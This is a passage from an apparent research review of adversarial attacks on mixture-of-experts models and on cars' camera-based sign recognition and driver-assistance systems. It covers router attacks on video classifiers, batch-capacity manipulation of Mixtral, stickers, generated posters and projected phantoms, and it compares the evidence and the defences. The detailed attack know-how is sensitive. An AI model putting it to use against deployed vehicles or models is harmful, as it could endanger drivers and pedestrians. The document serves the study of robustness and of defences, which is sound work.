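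The defence's robustness to a new attack is less certain. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Yet the ordinary mixture's accuracy under J-TLGA rises from 4.73% to 5.17% when the budget grows from 12/255 to 14/255, so the attack evidently doesn't always find the worst change. AutoAttack is also meant to be a more severe test than PGD, but it leaves this mixture with higher accuracy.

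J-TLAT's results under the router attack are even stranger, with accuracy staying at about 52% at all four budgets from 8/255 to 14/255. The router may have become steady, or training may have flattened the gradient that the attack follows. If the gradient is flat, an attack that did not rely on it could do better. Some defences against video attacks, such as frame shuffling, looked strong until they were tested against an attacker who took them into account. The joint attack does get more effective as the budget grows, cutting J-TLAT's accuracy to 21.98% at 14/255. The 33.96% is best taken as an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain after an attack by a determined white-box attacker.

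### Whether routing adds or removes weakness

In theory, routing could make a model either weaker or stronger. Switching between experts can produce sudden jumps in the output, but an expert that handles only one kind of input may be less sensitive to changes than a single network that handles every kind. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis by Puigcerver and colleagues, which found that a sparse mixture can have a smaller Lipschitz constant than a dense model. Training won't necessarily produce such a mixture, however, and most of the relevant experiments used still images.

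In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues studied attacks on mixture-of-experts models that have a router in each of many layers. Each expert is a subset of the filters in its layer, and the experts that the routers choose form a path through the network. A perturbation can change the path or make the existing path give a wrong answer, which they call a "two-way attack mode".

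The researchers first tested how much a stable router helps by adversarially training only the routers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 0% to 37.64%, but a dense network no bigger than a single path reached 47.68% with ordinary adversarial training. Across 10,000 attacked images, the path stayed the same in 76.27% of cases, but the model still misclassified more than half of those images. Protecting the router is therefore useful but far from sufficient.

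They then trained the rest of the network as well, which raised overall robustness but made the routers easier to mislead again. A router learns to choose among the experts as they are at the time, so its training may no longer fit if they change. Zhang, Cai and colleagues concluded that routers and experts adapt badly to each other when a single procedure trains them together. Their remedy, AdvMoE, holds the experts fixed while it trains the routers under attack, then holds the routers fixed while it trains the experts, and repeats this throughout training.

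With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies under PGD were:

| Model | Robust accuracy | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 45.57% | 0.15 |
| Small dense network, the size of one path | 48.12% | 0.14 |
| Full dense network | 50.13% | 0.54 |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 51.83% | 0.15 |

The small dense network was more robust than the ordinarily hardened mixture in all 12 combinations of network and dataset tested, so adding a router and more experts to a small network made it less robust, even though the mixture had more parameters. AdvMoE reversed this result and also beat the full dense network in nine of the 12 combinations. Its lead was usually one to four points, but it was less than half a point under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Training with AdvMoE takes about twice as much computation as the ordinary method.

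Zhang, Xu and colleagues saw a related problem as training went on. Under ordinary adversarial training, the accuracy of their mixture dropped sharply between the 80th and 90th passes over the data, on clean and attacked images alike. They explain that the router had begun to send attacked images to a different expert, one that training had not yet hardened. Their method, RT-ER, adds a term to the loss:

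CE(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x))

F is the whole mixture, and f₂ is the expert with the second-highest weight on the attacked image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how much the term counts. The second expert must give nearly the same answer on the clean and the attacked image, so switching to it does less damage. This is similar to the second step of J-TLAT, which also trains experts that an attack might cause the model to use.

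RT-ER raised robust accuracy under PGD from 53.74% to 69.09% and lowered clean accuracy by a little over one point. Its robust accuracy is 17 points above AdvMoE's on the same dataset, at the same budget and with networks from the same family. This large lead calls for caution, because PGD against the whole model exposed less than half of the undefended mixture's weakness in the same study. RT-ER kept 75.71% accuracy under attacks on the experts and 72.28% under attacks on the router, so at least those attacks did not expose a hidden weakness. The specialised router attack from the video experiment might be a harder test.

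Pavlitska and colleagues judged routing more favourably. They took ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, standard image networks, and replaced a block near the output with a layer of experts, usually four. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one such layer made the network more robust than the dense original without lowering its accuracy on clean images. Without adversarial training, the experts helped little or not at all. Robustness rose with the number of experts up to about eight and then fell, perhaps because each expert received too few training images. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also found robust training harder with ten experts than with a few.

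A difference in design may explain why ordinary adversarial training worked here but failed for Zhang, Cai and colleagues. Pavlitska and colleagues put a router in one place and keep the rest of the network dense. The other mixtures have a router in every expert layer, and an attacker can change the path at any router. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and they also used different datasets and baselines.

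One of their side results suggests that the router itself can limit robustness. Developers add a balancing term to the loss to stop a router from sending everything to the same expert, but with one common version, the switch loss, most images still went to very few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues then switched the router off and sent every attacked image to one fixed expert. In three of five models, some of the fixed experts were more robust than the complete mixture, and the best beat the dense original by up to 7.5 points. The router usually chose well on clean images, but under attack it didn't choose the most robust experts. Those experts had probably become robust because they received so much of the adversarial training.

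In the video experiment, a mixture with ordinary adversarial training is also less accurate than the alternatives under PGD at 8/255, with 19.23% compared with 24.84% for the dense network and 23.85% for a smaller network without a router. But the dense network has higher clean accuracy to begin with, and at 14/255 the gap between it and the mixture nearly disappears (14.73% and 14.62%). Under a single-step attack at 8/255, the mixture is about a percentage point ahead.

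Researchers cannot use the joint attack to test whether the dense network is safer, because that network has no router to attack. The Lipschitz loss and the per-frame steps would work on a dense network, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. They also gave the dense network only ordinary adversarial training, so J-TLAT's lead over it under PGD (36.37% against 24.84%) combines the effects of the mixture and the better training. Training a dense network on the stronger attack would separate these effects.

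These studies show fairly consistently that a router adds a point of attack and that ordinary adversarial training often fails to protect it. When the training deals with routers and experts separately, a mixture can be as robust as a dense model or somewhat more so, while using less computation per answer. The evidence is more limited for video than for images because it comes from a single set of experiments.

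### From action clips to safety-critical video

Wang and colleagues motivate their work with driving and surveillance, but their experiment uses clips of everyday actions and sports, where a wrong label has no consequence. The setup has no alarm, second sensor or person who looks at the video before acting, so the results don't show whether an error would lead to a wrong action in a real system.

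These models also often fail without being attacked. Even the best version, J-TLAT, misclassifies 45.71% of unaltered clips. The joint attack raises that by 20.33 points to 66.04%, so even if someone attacked every clip, more than two thirds of the errors would have occurred without the attack. Nobody is likely to let a classifier this inaccurate decide when to brake a car or call an ambulance, and networks will have to improve before attacks become a pressing concern.

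Low accuracy also makes it hard to judge what the defence is worth. Every model in the main comparison had some form of adversarial training, so the results don't show how accurate the same mixture would have been with normal training, which is the number needed for the break-even calculation of Raff and colleagues. Among models that must be robust, J-TLAT looks like a clear improvement, since it beats ordinary adversarial training on both clean and attacked clips. But for an operator who expects few attacks, a mixture with normal training might well be better.

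The attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the model, because J-TLGA uses the gradients of the router and the experts, which outsiders don't have for a private model. Wang and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, which use a perturbation made on one network against another. A perturbation from a 3D ResNet reduced a target of the same type to 20.15% accuracy, but left two other video networks, SlowFast and R(2+1)D, with 81.79% and 66.90%. Across all pairs of different networks, the target's accuracy stayed between 67% and 82%. Ordinary PGD transferred even less well, leaving 85% to 96%. These figures are higher than the clean accuracies in the main comparison, so they must come from other models or count only clips that the target first classified correctly. Either way, an outsider who doesn't know the type of network would fail most of the time.

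Unlike an outsider, a developer has full access to the model and can run the white-box attacks before anyone else does. For a developer, the most useful result is the gap between 22.09% under ordinary PGD and 4.95% under the joint attack. If a company has tested its video mixture only as a single function, its claim that the model withstands small perturbations could be wrong by a wide margin. Attacking the router and the experts separately would be an easy way to check, and the result wouldn't depend on how likely a real attack is.

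The result may not carry over directly to larger models. In this experiment, the router chooses one of four complete networks for each clip, so changing its choice replaces nearly the whole computation. A model that routes each small piece of a video in many layers makes thousands of such choices. Changing one would have much less effect, but an attacker would have many more to target. Wang and colleagues did not test which of these two effects is stronger.

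## Mixture-of-experts models that already process video

Companies already sell large mixture-of-experts models that accept video. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro takes text, images, audio and video, and sends each token to a subset of its parameters. In a video, a token typically represents a small patch of the picture. Google offers the model in its own apps and, through cloud services, to companies building on it.

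Google's newer models also take video, but their architecture is harder to confirm. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists "complex video reasoning" among that model's uses and reports a score of 85.4% on LVBench, a test of understanding long videos, but it refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the architecture.

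Three Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, followed in autumn 2026, and Google's *See what 14 builders are making with Gemini 4 models* explains what each is for. Neon can process video together with documents and audio, and it replaces Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index had no entry for any of the three. They may well be mixtures of experts too, but this is a guess based on the older models.

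Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3-VL in dense and mixture-of-experts versions. The mixture-of-experts versions are 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B, where the first number is the total parameters in billions and the second is the billions active for each token. The larger model uses about 9% of its parameters per token. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, which also takes video, has about 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion (15%) are active, according to NVIDIA's *Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT*.

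Anyone can download Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, so an attacker can compute the gradients of the routers and experts. The joint attack of Wang and colleagues requires these gradients, which Google keeps private for Gemini. But even if a supplier says that its camera product runs on Qwen3-VL, the product may not contain a router, because four of the model's six sizes are dense.

### Routers in driving research

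In *DriveMoE*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave a driving model two routers, one to choose between camera views and one to choose between driving skills. They tested the model in CARLA, a driving simulator.

The model always receives the current and previous pictures from the front camera. The camera router uses the next point on the planned route and a summary of the front picture to give each camera view a probability. The model then adds the most probable view to its input. The router chooses before the main network runs, so the model does not process the views it leaves out. One decision takes 260 milliseconds with a single added view and 700 milliseconds in a version that processes all six cameras.

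The skill router works in the part of the model that plans the car's path. One expert in that part always runs, and six others specialise in merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way, obeying traffic signs and leaving a parking space. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the router. The token-level version chooses among the six experts separately for each time step of the planned path. The trajectory-level version averages all the steps and chooses once for the whole path. The model completed 48.64% of 220 simulated routes in time and without a traffic violation with the trajectory-level version, compared with 35.45% with the token-level version.

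*MoSE* and two newer models use routers in different ways. *MoSE* (2025) first trains its router on a small set of labelled examples to distinguish driving skills rather than tokens. In *AgentMoT* (2026), a router chooses among three driving pathways built from larger components. The model is a mixture of transformers, a related design in which the components have their own parameters but share the attention step that combines information from different tokens. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) describes a robot model whose router makes one choice and applies it in every expert layer, so each expert becomes a complete behaviour.

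| Model | What the router receives | What it chooses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video classifier of Wang and colleagues | The whole clip | One of four complete networks | Once per clip |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A token | A subset of the parameters | For every token |
| DriveMoE, camera router | The front picture and the next route point | One more camera view | Once per decision |
| DriveMoE, skill router (trajectory level) | The average over the planned path | Experts for a driving skill | Once per path |
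| Robot model | Camera pictures, an instruction and the robot's own state | The same experts in every expert layer | Once per short sequence of actions |

The robot's router is the most similar to the whole-clip router because it selects once which experts run throughout. But the robot's experts only produce the movements, after one shared network has processed the pictures.

### Products, pilots and prototypes

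DriveMoE is a research prototype that Yang and colleagues presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Its results come from a simulator, not from public roads, and it is far from good enough to sell. Even without an attacker, it failed more than half of the test routes and passed only 65.45% of the emergency braking tests. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists further research on driving, including a method that combines estimates of a vehicle's movement from several cameras.

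Gemini 3 Pro is a general-purpose commercial product. Its model card lists apps, developer tools and cloud services, but no car, monitoring system or medical device. The model could still be used in these, because a company that pays for access can build it into its own product. A carmaker or hospital software supplier could also have trained its own mixture-of-experts model, and a buyer would have trouble telling from the product's behaviour.

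The evidence therefore confirms that mixture-of-experts models process video in general-purpose products and research prototypes. It neither confirms nor rules out their use in cars on sale, road pilots, camera-monitoring products or hospitals.

This weakens one part of the argument for priority, the claim that attacks on routers endanger people. Supporting that claim requires finding a router in a product whose output can lead to injury, and the clearest examples so far are chatbots and a simulated car. The case for protecting a camera that can trigger an injury doesn't depend on whether its model has a router, because dense video models also fail under attack.

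Operators can find out whether this concerns them by asking the supplier whether the model has a router, what the router chooses between, and whether anyone has attacked the router separately from the rest of the model. It makes little sense to pay for training like J-TLAT, the three-step defence by Wang and colleagues, until they have the answers.

### What carries over from the video experiment

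The testing method is the most useful part to carry over to these models. A developer can attack the router and the experts separately in any of them if the router's scores change smoothly with the input. The Lipschitz loss needs only gradients, so it also works on these models. Separate step sizes for each frame could strengthen attacks on a model that takes a long clip, but would add little against DriveMoE, which uses only two consecutive front-view images and one other view.

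Steering the input to the lowest-scored expert is harder to transfer. In the classifier of Wang and colleagues there is one choice to change. Suppose instead that a video becomes 1,000 tokens and passes through 30 layers with routers. The model then makes 30,000 routing choices, and the attacker needs one perturbation that changes enough of them in a harmful way:

maximise Σₗ Σₜ L(Rₗₜ(x + δ), rₗₜ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

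Here Rₗₜ(x + δ) is the set of scores that the router in layer l gives token t, and rₗₜ is the expert it ranked first before δ was added. The routing choices also depend on one another, because a change in an early layer alters what later routers receive. A small change could therefore spread, or the remaining tokens could compensate for the few sent to different experts.

With a skill router, the lowest-scored expert may not be the most dangerous one. An attacker who wanted a collision would prefer the overtaking expert when the car should brake, whatever its score. Routing errors are common even without an attack. The skill router's accuracy is 65.40%, so it disagrees with the labelled skill in about a third of cases. Not every disagreement does harm, because more than one skill may suit a scene.

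Yang and colleagues account for such errors in training. The model first uses the labelled views and skills, then the routers' own choices, so that the experts learn to handle routing errors. This resembles the second step of J-TLAT, which trains the experts that an attack might activate. But DriveMoE's experts are trained on naturally occurring routing errors, which are probably milder than the ones an attacker would look for.

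If DriveMoE's camera router chooses wrongly, the planner never receives a picture it needed. The whole-clip classifier doesn't have this risk, because whichever expert runs still receives the whole clip. Since the router relies on the front picture, a change in front of the car could in principle make it leave out the picture showing a vehicle approaching from behind on the left. This would not hide an obstacle straight ahead, because the two front pictures always stay in. The possibility follows from the design, but nobody has produced this error on a car.

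In the driving and robot models, another part may be easier to attack than the router. DriveMoE passes images through PaliGemma, a public model that Yang and colleagues retrained for driving, before they reach the skill experts. An attacker who distorts PaliGemma's output gives every expert the wrong information without having to change the routing. Lu and colleagues attacked action detectors this way through a public video model, and retraining that model gave only slight protection.

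The defence would be easier to copy in a small model than in a large one. A developer could plausibly train each of DriveMoE's six skill experts on attacked inputs. Training Gemini or the larger Qwen3-VL this way would take far more computation, because every training step would have to include an attack on a very large model. The experiment's accuracies don't apply to models this different.

### When one input affects another

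Companies usually run large models on many inputs at once, in batches, to make full use of the hardware. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) shows how one input in a batch can change the answer to another in some mixture-of-experts models.

The problem arises when each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens. A common rule sets the limit at:

B = kCN / n, rounded to a whole number

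N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts, k is the number of experts each token goes to, and C is a safety margin. With 96 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and a margin of 1.6, each expert accepts 38 tokens.

Suppose a batch contains two inputs of two tokens each, and all four tokens are best suited to the same expert, which has room for only two. If the router processes the first input before the second, the first input's tokens fill the expert, and the second input's tokens must skip the layer or go to a less suitable expert. The model's output for the second input then depends on what the first one contained. An attacker who can place inputs in the same batch could fill an expert on purpose.

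The same rule exists in image models. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) calculates the limit from all the images in a batch, and an expert doesn't process tokens beyond it. On a server that handles many surveillance cameras, a crowded scene from one camera might therefore displace tokens from another, even if nobody intended it. A car that runs its own model has no inputs from other users in the batch, though images from its own cameras might compete for the experts' capacity.

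Hayes and colleagues call their demonstration a proof of concept in a toy setting, and the conditions favoured the attacker. They asked Mixtral, an open language model, for 1 + 1 and changed its most likely answer from 2 to 1 by choosing the other seven inputs in the batch. They also controlled the order of the batch, and the correct answer started with a probability of only 25.9%. Mixtral normally does not limit how many tokens each expert can take, and it was not vulnerable until they added a limit. The attack succeeded when each expert could take up to 40% of the batch's tokens and failed at 50% or more.

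The surest remedy is to remove the limit or set it as high as the number of tokens in the batch, though this can waste memory and computation. A larger safety margin or a random order makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee protection. For sensitive inputs, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the model twice with the batch in different orders and investigating any large difference between the answers.

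Their experiment is evidence about a design, but whether a system in use today has the problem depends on its settings. The Gemini 3 Pro model card doesn't give a limit for the experts or describe how Google forms batches. An operator who runs a model on its own servers can test for the effect by processing the same clip alone and then in several full batches. Rounding may shift the scores slightly, but a large change would be a reason to check the limit.

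## Altered signs, projected objects and unexpected braking in cars

Commercial cars test the case for giving these attacks priority more directly than laboratory classifiers do, because researchers can drive a car past an altered sign and record how it reacts. Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen for reading road signs. A neural network searches the frames for signs, and other software decides what to show the driver. In some cars, including Teslas, the driving system can also respond to a sign without the driver's input.

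An attacker can try to hide a real sign from the network, for instance with stickers, or to create a fake one with a poster that the network would label as a sign but a person would not. A car that relies on its camera could enter a junction without slowing if it misses a stop sign, or brake on an open road if it detects a fake one. Carmakers keep their models private, so an outsider has to use a transfer attack.

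### Stickers on signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign attacks on four commercial car models. This is a different group from the one that attacked the video mixture of experts. Only two earlier studies had tested such attacks on a commercial car, each on a single model. The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from best-selling brands, but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result came from which car.

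They tried only to hide signs, since this disables the function most directly. They rebuilt three published methods (RP₂, SIB and FTE) and used each to design stickers against two public detection models. This gave six sets of stickers for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign. They drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph, three times per combination, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the display failed to show the sign when the driver would need it. With unaltered signs, the displays were right every time.

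| Car and sign | Sets of stickers tried | Sets that hid the sign | Does the car store detected signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations, or 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Those two worked in all three runs. One of them used RP₂, for which the original paper reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE had a reported transfer rate of 89.8% and had already fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. An attack's results on academic models were therefore a poor guide to which car it would fool.

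The two averages measure somewhat different things. The original papers mostly counted the frames, or stretches of road, in which an attack worked, while the new test counted whole approaches to a sign. Three runs per combination is also a very small sample. At the 95% confidence level, a set of stickers that failed all three times could have a true success rate as high as about 63%, and one that worked all three times could have a true rate as low as about 37%. Wang, Xie and colleagues reply that the results never varied within a combination, so a few more runs would probably not have changed the outcome.

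They also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts the total sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. The test is good evidence that published attacks don't work on commercial cars in general. It is much weaker evidence about any particular car, since the second car in the table was clearly vulnerable.

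In all these tests, an attack succeeded if a symbol was missing from the dashboard. A driver could still read the sign through the windscreen despite the stickers on it. The risk would be greater in a car that stops for signs by itself, and greater still if nobody is watching the road.

### Why remembered signs are hard to hide

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that a major reason for the failures is a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

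A stored sign makes hiding harder and inventing easier. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment at which the system could detect it, because one detection is enough for the system to store it. To invent a sign, the attack only has to work once. Write h for the chance of hiding a sign at one moment, a for the chance of inventing one, and m for the number of moments. If the moments are independent:

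probability of hiding the sign = hᵐ

probability of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

To illustrate with made-up rates, an attack that hides a sign with a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 moments succeeds at all 20 with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that invents a sign with a probability of only 0.1 at each moment succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

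The number of moments, m, depends on the car's speed: m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance over which the system can read the sign, v is the speed and t is the time the system needs to store a detection. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the length of the approach in the car-park test. If t is one second, that gives about 22 moments, close to the number in the illustration. At 30 mph, the same distance takes less than four seconds, which gives about four moments. The hiding attack then succeeds 66% of the time and the inventing attack 34%, reversing the order.

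The slow speed in the test may therefore have made the stickers look less dangerous than they would be on a road. The size of this effect depends on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The researchers tried displays as short as one second, which was always long enough for the three cars that store signs. If a tenth of a second is enough, a car at 30 mph still has dozens of chances to detect the sign.

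The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because stickers that work at 20 metres will usually work at 19. If each attack in the illustration either worked at all 20 moments or failed at all of them, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the inventing attack only 10%. Even without independence, inventing can't be harder than hiding if the two attacks work at exactly the same moments, because an attack that works at every moment also works at one.

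Wang, Xie and colleagues used this reasoning to reassess the three attacks. They printed the stickers, measured outdoors how often each attack hid a stop sign at different distances, and calculated the chance of hiding it during a whole approach. They averaged this chance over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and values of t from 0.05 seconds to one second. The attacks were white-box, so the results are close to the best an attacker could expect from these methods.

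| Distance from the sign | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its simple average success rate across distances is above 50%. If the car stores the signs it detects, however, the result depends mostly on the distances where the attack is weakest, and the success rate falls to 6.6%. FTE is weakest farther from the sign than RP₂, but the outcome is much the same.

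This calculation counts an attack as a failure even if the car first detects the sign very late. That makes sense for speed limits, which the tested cars display only after passing the sign, but it underestimates attacks on stop signs. Even with hard braking, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, so if it first detected the sign 8 metres away, it would still enter the junction. An attacker therefore only has to hide a stop sign until the car is too close to stop in time.

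Memory probably doesn't fully explain the failed attacks. The only car without it resisted all six sets of stickers, and both successes were against a car that has it. Many of the stickers may not have transferred to the cars' detection models, as happens with many transfer attacks. Separating the two causes would require the detector's output for each frame, but the cars show only the final result. On six academic models that were not used to prepare the stickers, the estimated success rate with memory was 12.6%. This is in line with the result on the cars, but two successes in 30 would fit almost any true rate between 1% and 22%.

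A carmaker's defence against invented signs needs to be much more reliable than its defence against hidden ones, because it has to work at every moment. The car only has to detect a hidden sign once, provided that it does so early enough.

### Posters that cars read as signs

Making a car detect a sign that isn't there should therefore be a more promising attack on commercial cars than hiding a real one. SIB can do both, and on the six academic models its estimated success rate with memory was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making a false one appear. Newer tests on cars suggest the same.

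*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator to produce pictures that resemble graffiti or a logo but that detection models label as a particular sign. The attack works because a picture can keep the features that models use to recognise a sign without those that people use. When the researchers removed the word "STOP" from pictures of a stop sign, 19% of people's answers still identified it as one, while a detection model did so for 82% of the pictures.

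The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and placed them either in front of a car or off to the side. They drove two commercial cars of different brands past the posters, ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the dashboard or central screen displayed a sign that was not there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. After each run, the researchers moved the car away and checked that its memory was clear, so a stored sign could not count twice.

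The 97% rate for invented signs and the 6.67% rate for hidden signs fit the memory argument well, but they aren't a direct test of it because the two studies used different attack methods, cars and signs. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two cars and two types of sign. A fairer comparison would use one method to hide and invent the same sign in front of the same car.

The posters caused unwanted stops only in a simulator, where the car stopped for an invented stop sign in all ten runs. Posters made with three earlier methods caused no stops. Ma and colleagues explain that the simulated car recognised those posters only at short range, when it had too little time to react. An invented sign has to work only once to put a symbol on a display, but to make a car stop it must also be detected early enough for the car to react.

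The posters would also attract some attention. Of 121 people who looked at pictures of various attacks, 21% took the posters for a real sign and 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life. The attack caused false detections of a stop sign in 47.8% of frames at night, compared with 85.4% in sunshine. It caused false detections of a speed limit sign in more than 96% of frames whatever the light. These detection rates come from a research model, so they don't show how the commercial cars would perform after dark.

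Ma and colleagues tried several defences on their research model, and the results show that a defence can do more harm than the attack. NutNet, which looks for suspicious patches and removes them, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model then detected only 4% of real signs. A car with this defence would miss nearly every sign. NAPGuard, a more cautious patch detector, left 97% of real signs detectable but let 83% of the attacks through. Ma and colleagues think it would be better to train models to pay more attention to the text on signs, as people do. An attacker would then have to include text that people can read, which would show them that the sign is fake.

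A simpler check against a map might stop the most dangerous cases. For example, a car could ignore a 5 km/h limit on a motorway or prompt the driver to confirm it. Most cars don't appear to make such a check. Of the 13 brands for which Wang, Xie and colleagues found evidence of sign recognition, 12 mention only a camera in their manuals and on their websites. However, maps can be out of date, and they don't include genuine temporary signs at roadworks.

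### Projected people and half-second signs

Attackers don't need a specially designed pattern if a car reacts to an ordinary picture. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested commercial driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with "phantoms", depthless images of objects shown by a projector or a screen. The systems were a Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware and the Mobileye 630. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected on the road, and the Mobileye issued false notices about projected road signs. An abstract of the work quoted by the trade news site Security Affairs lists steering into the oncoming lane among the reactions.

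Nassi and colleagues made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road by showing a stop sign for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a screen. A car at 30 mph travels less than two metres in that time, and a driver could easily miss the sign. The equipment cost a few hundred dollars, and the attack required no knowledge of the model. The researchers point out that an attacker could work from a distance by hacking an internet-connected billboard or mounting a projector on a drone.

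Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, describe a test that used a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, powered by another car. A stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of a fast-food advertisement, and a Tesla with Autopilot engaged stopped. The researchers did not hack a real billboard, which would be much larger but also farther from the car's path, so the result may not carry over exactly.

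The Tesla braked for the projected pedestrian even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect. Nassi and colleagues believe the manufacturer chose a "better safe than sorry" policy. This would be reasonable when no attacker is around, because failing to brake for a real person is far worse than braking for nobody, but it also means that an attacker has to fool only one sensor. Adding sensors protects against phantoms only if the software lets one sensor's reading override another's, and then a fault in the overriding sensor could make the car ignore a real pedestrian.

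Adversarial training would not help either, because the model correctly recognises a picture of a stop sign but mistakenly treats it as an object on the road. Nassi and colleagues proposed a separate check on whether a detected object is real. Four small networks assess its light, surface, depth and surroundings, and the system combines their outputs. All four contribute to every decision, so unlike a mixture of experts, the system has no router to attack. In their tests, it achieved a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. Using such a check to make a car brake less readily would require far more testing, because cameras on the road encounter millions of real people and signs in all kinds of light.

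These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They showed that a projected image could make a car on sale brake, which is a stronger result than making a display show the wrong symbol. But they used hardware from around 2020, and manufacturers have since changed both sensors and software, so the results don't show how a car built in 2026 would react.

### Models that go from camera to steering

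Some newer driving models, called end-to-end models, use one network to plan the car's path from camera images, with no separate sign reader or pedestrian detector. DriveMoE is one example. An attacker can target the planned path directly, without having to make the model mislabel any object.

How much harm this does depends on what happens after the first error. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded pictures, so its decisions do not affect the pictures that follow. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the model directs and produces the next picture from the new position. If an attack turns the car one degree off course at 30 mph and the model does not correct the error, the car will be about 23 centimetres from its intended path after one second and about 1.2 metres from it after five. An open-loop test can measure the one-degree error but not whether the car would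 recover.

*AD²* (2026), one of the closed-loop studies, used the CARLA simulator to test attacks that inject false signals into a car's camera. Altering only some of the frames made the driving significantly worse, because the unaltered frames in between did not give the models enough opportunity to recover. *AD²* also proposes a small network that detects such attacks, so that the car could switch to a backup controller. The tests assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. The paper argues that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which noise would disturb. That seems plausible, but as with frame shuffling, only an attack designed to evade the detector would test it.

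Closed-loop tests are still rare in research on these attacks, according to *AD²*. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test several planning models. It compared direct changes to the digital pictures with a patch, a single pattern that has to work in many scenes. The patch lowered the driving score of one model, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, while the digital attacks hurt its performance substantially. The paper attributes the small effect to the constraints on the patch, not to the model being robust. A roadside attacker faces those constraints too and can't alter the digital pictures, so the 3.3% is the more relevant figure for such an attacker, at least until someone designs a better patch. The paper does describe some of its patch results as a practical danger, but these also come from recordings.

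Other tests resemble real driving even less. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes a patch attack on driving systems based on multimodal models, which process pictures and text. The test used only the first frame from each of 1,000 driving scenes, and it targeted general-purpose models rather than models built for driving. Such a test can show that a patch changes what a chatbot would do when given one frame, but a car receives many more frames before it reaches the patch.

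End-to-end models may also lack the protection that memory gives a sign reader. DriveMoE uses only the current and previous front-camera images, so it cannot retain an earlier detection of a stop sign. An attack that hid the sign for only the last few seconds might therefore succeed. But a false sign that appeared only briefly might have no lasting effect, because the model plans again from new images. Nobody appears to have measured either effect on a commercial car, and a manufacturer could easily add a memory.

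### Braking without an attacker

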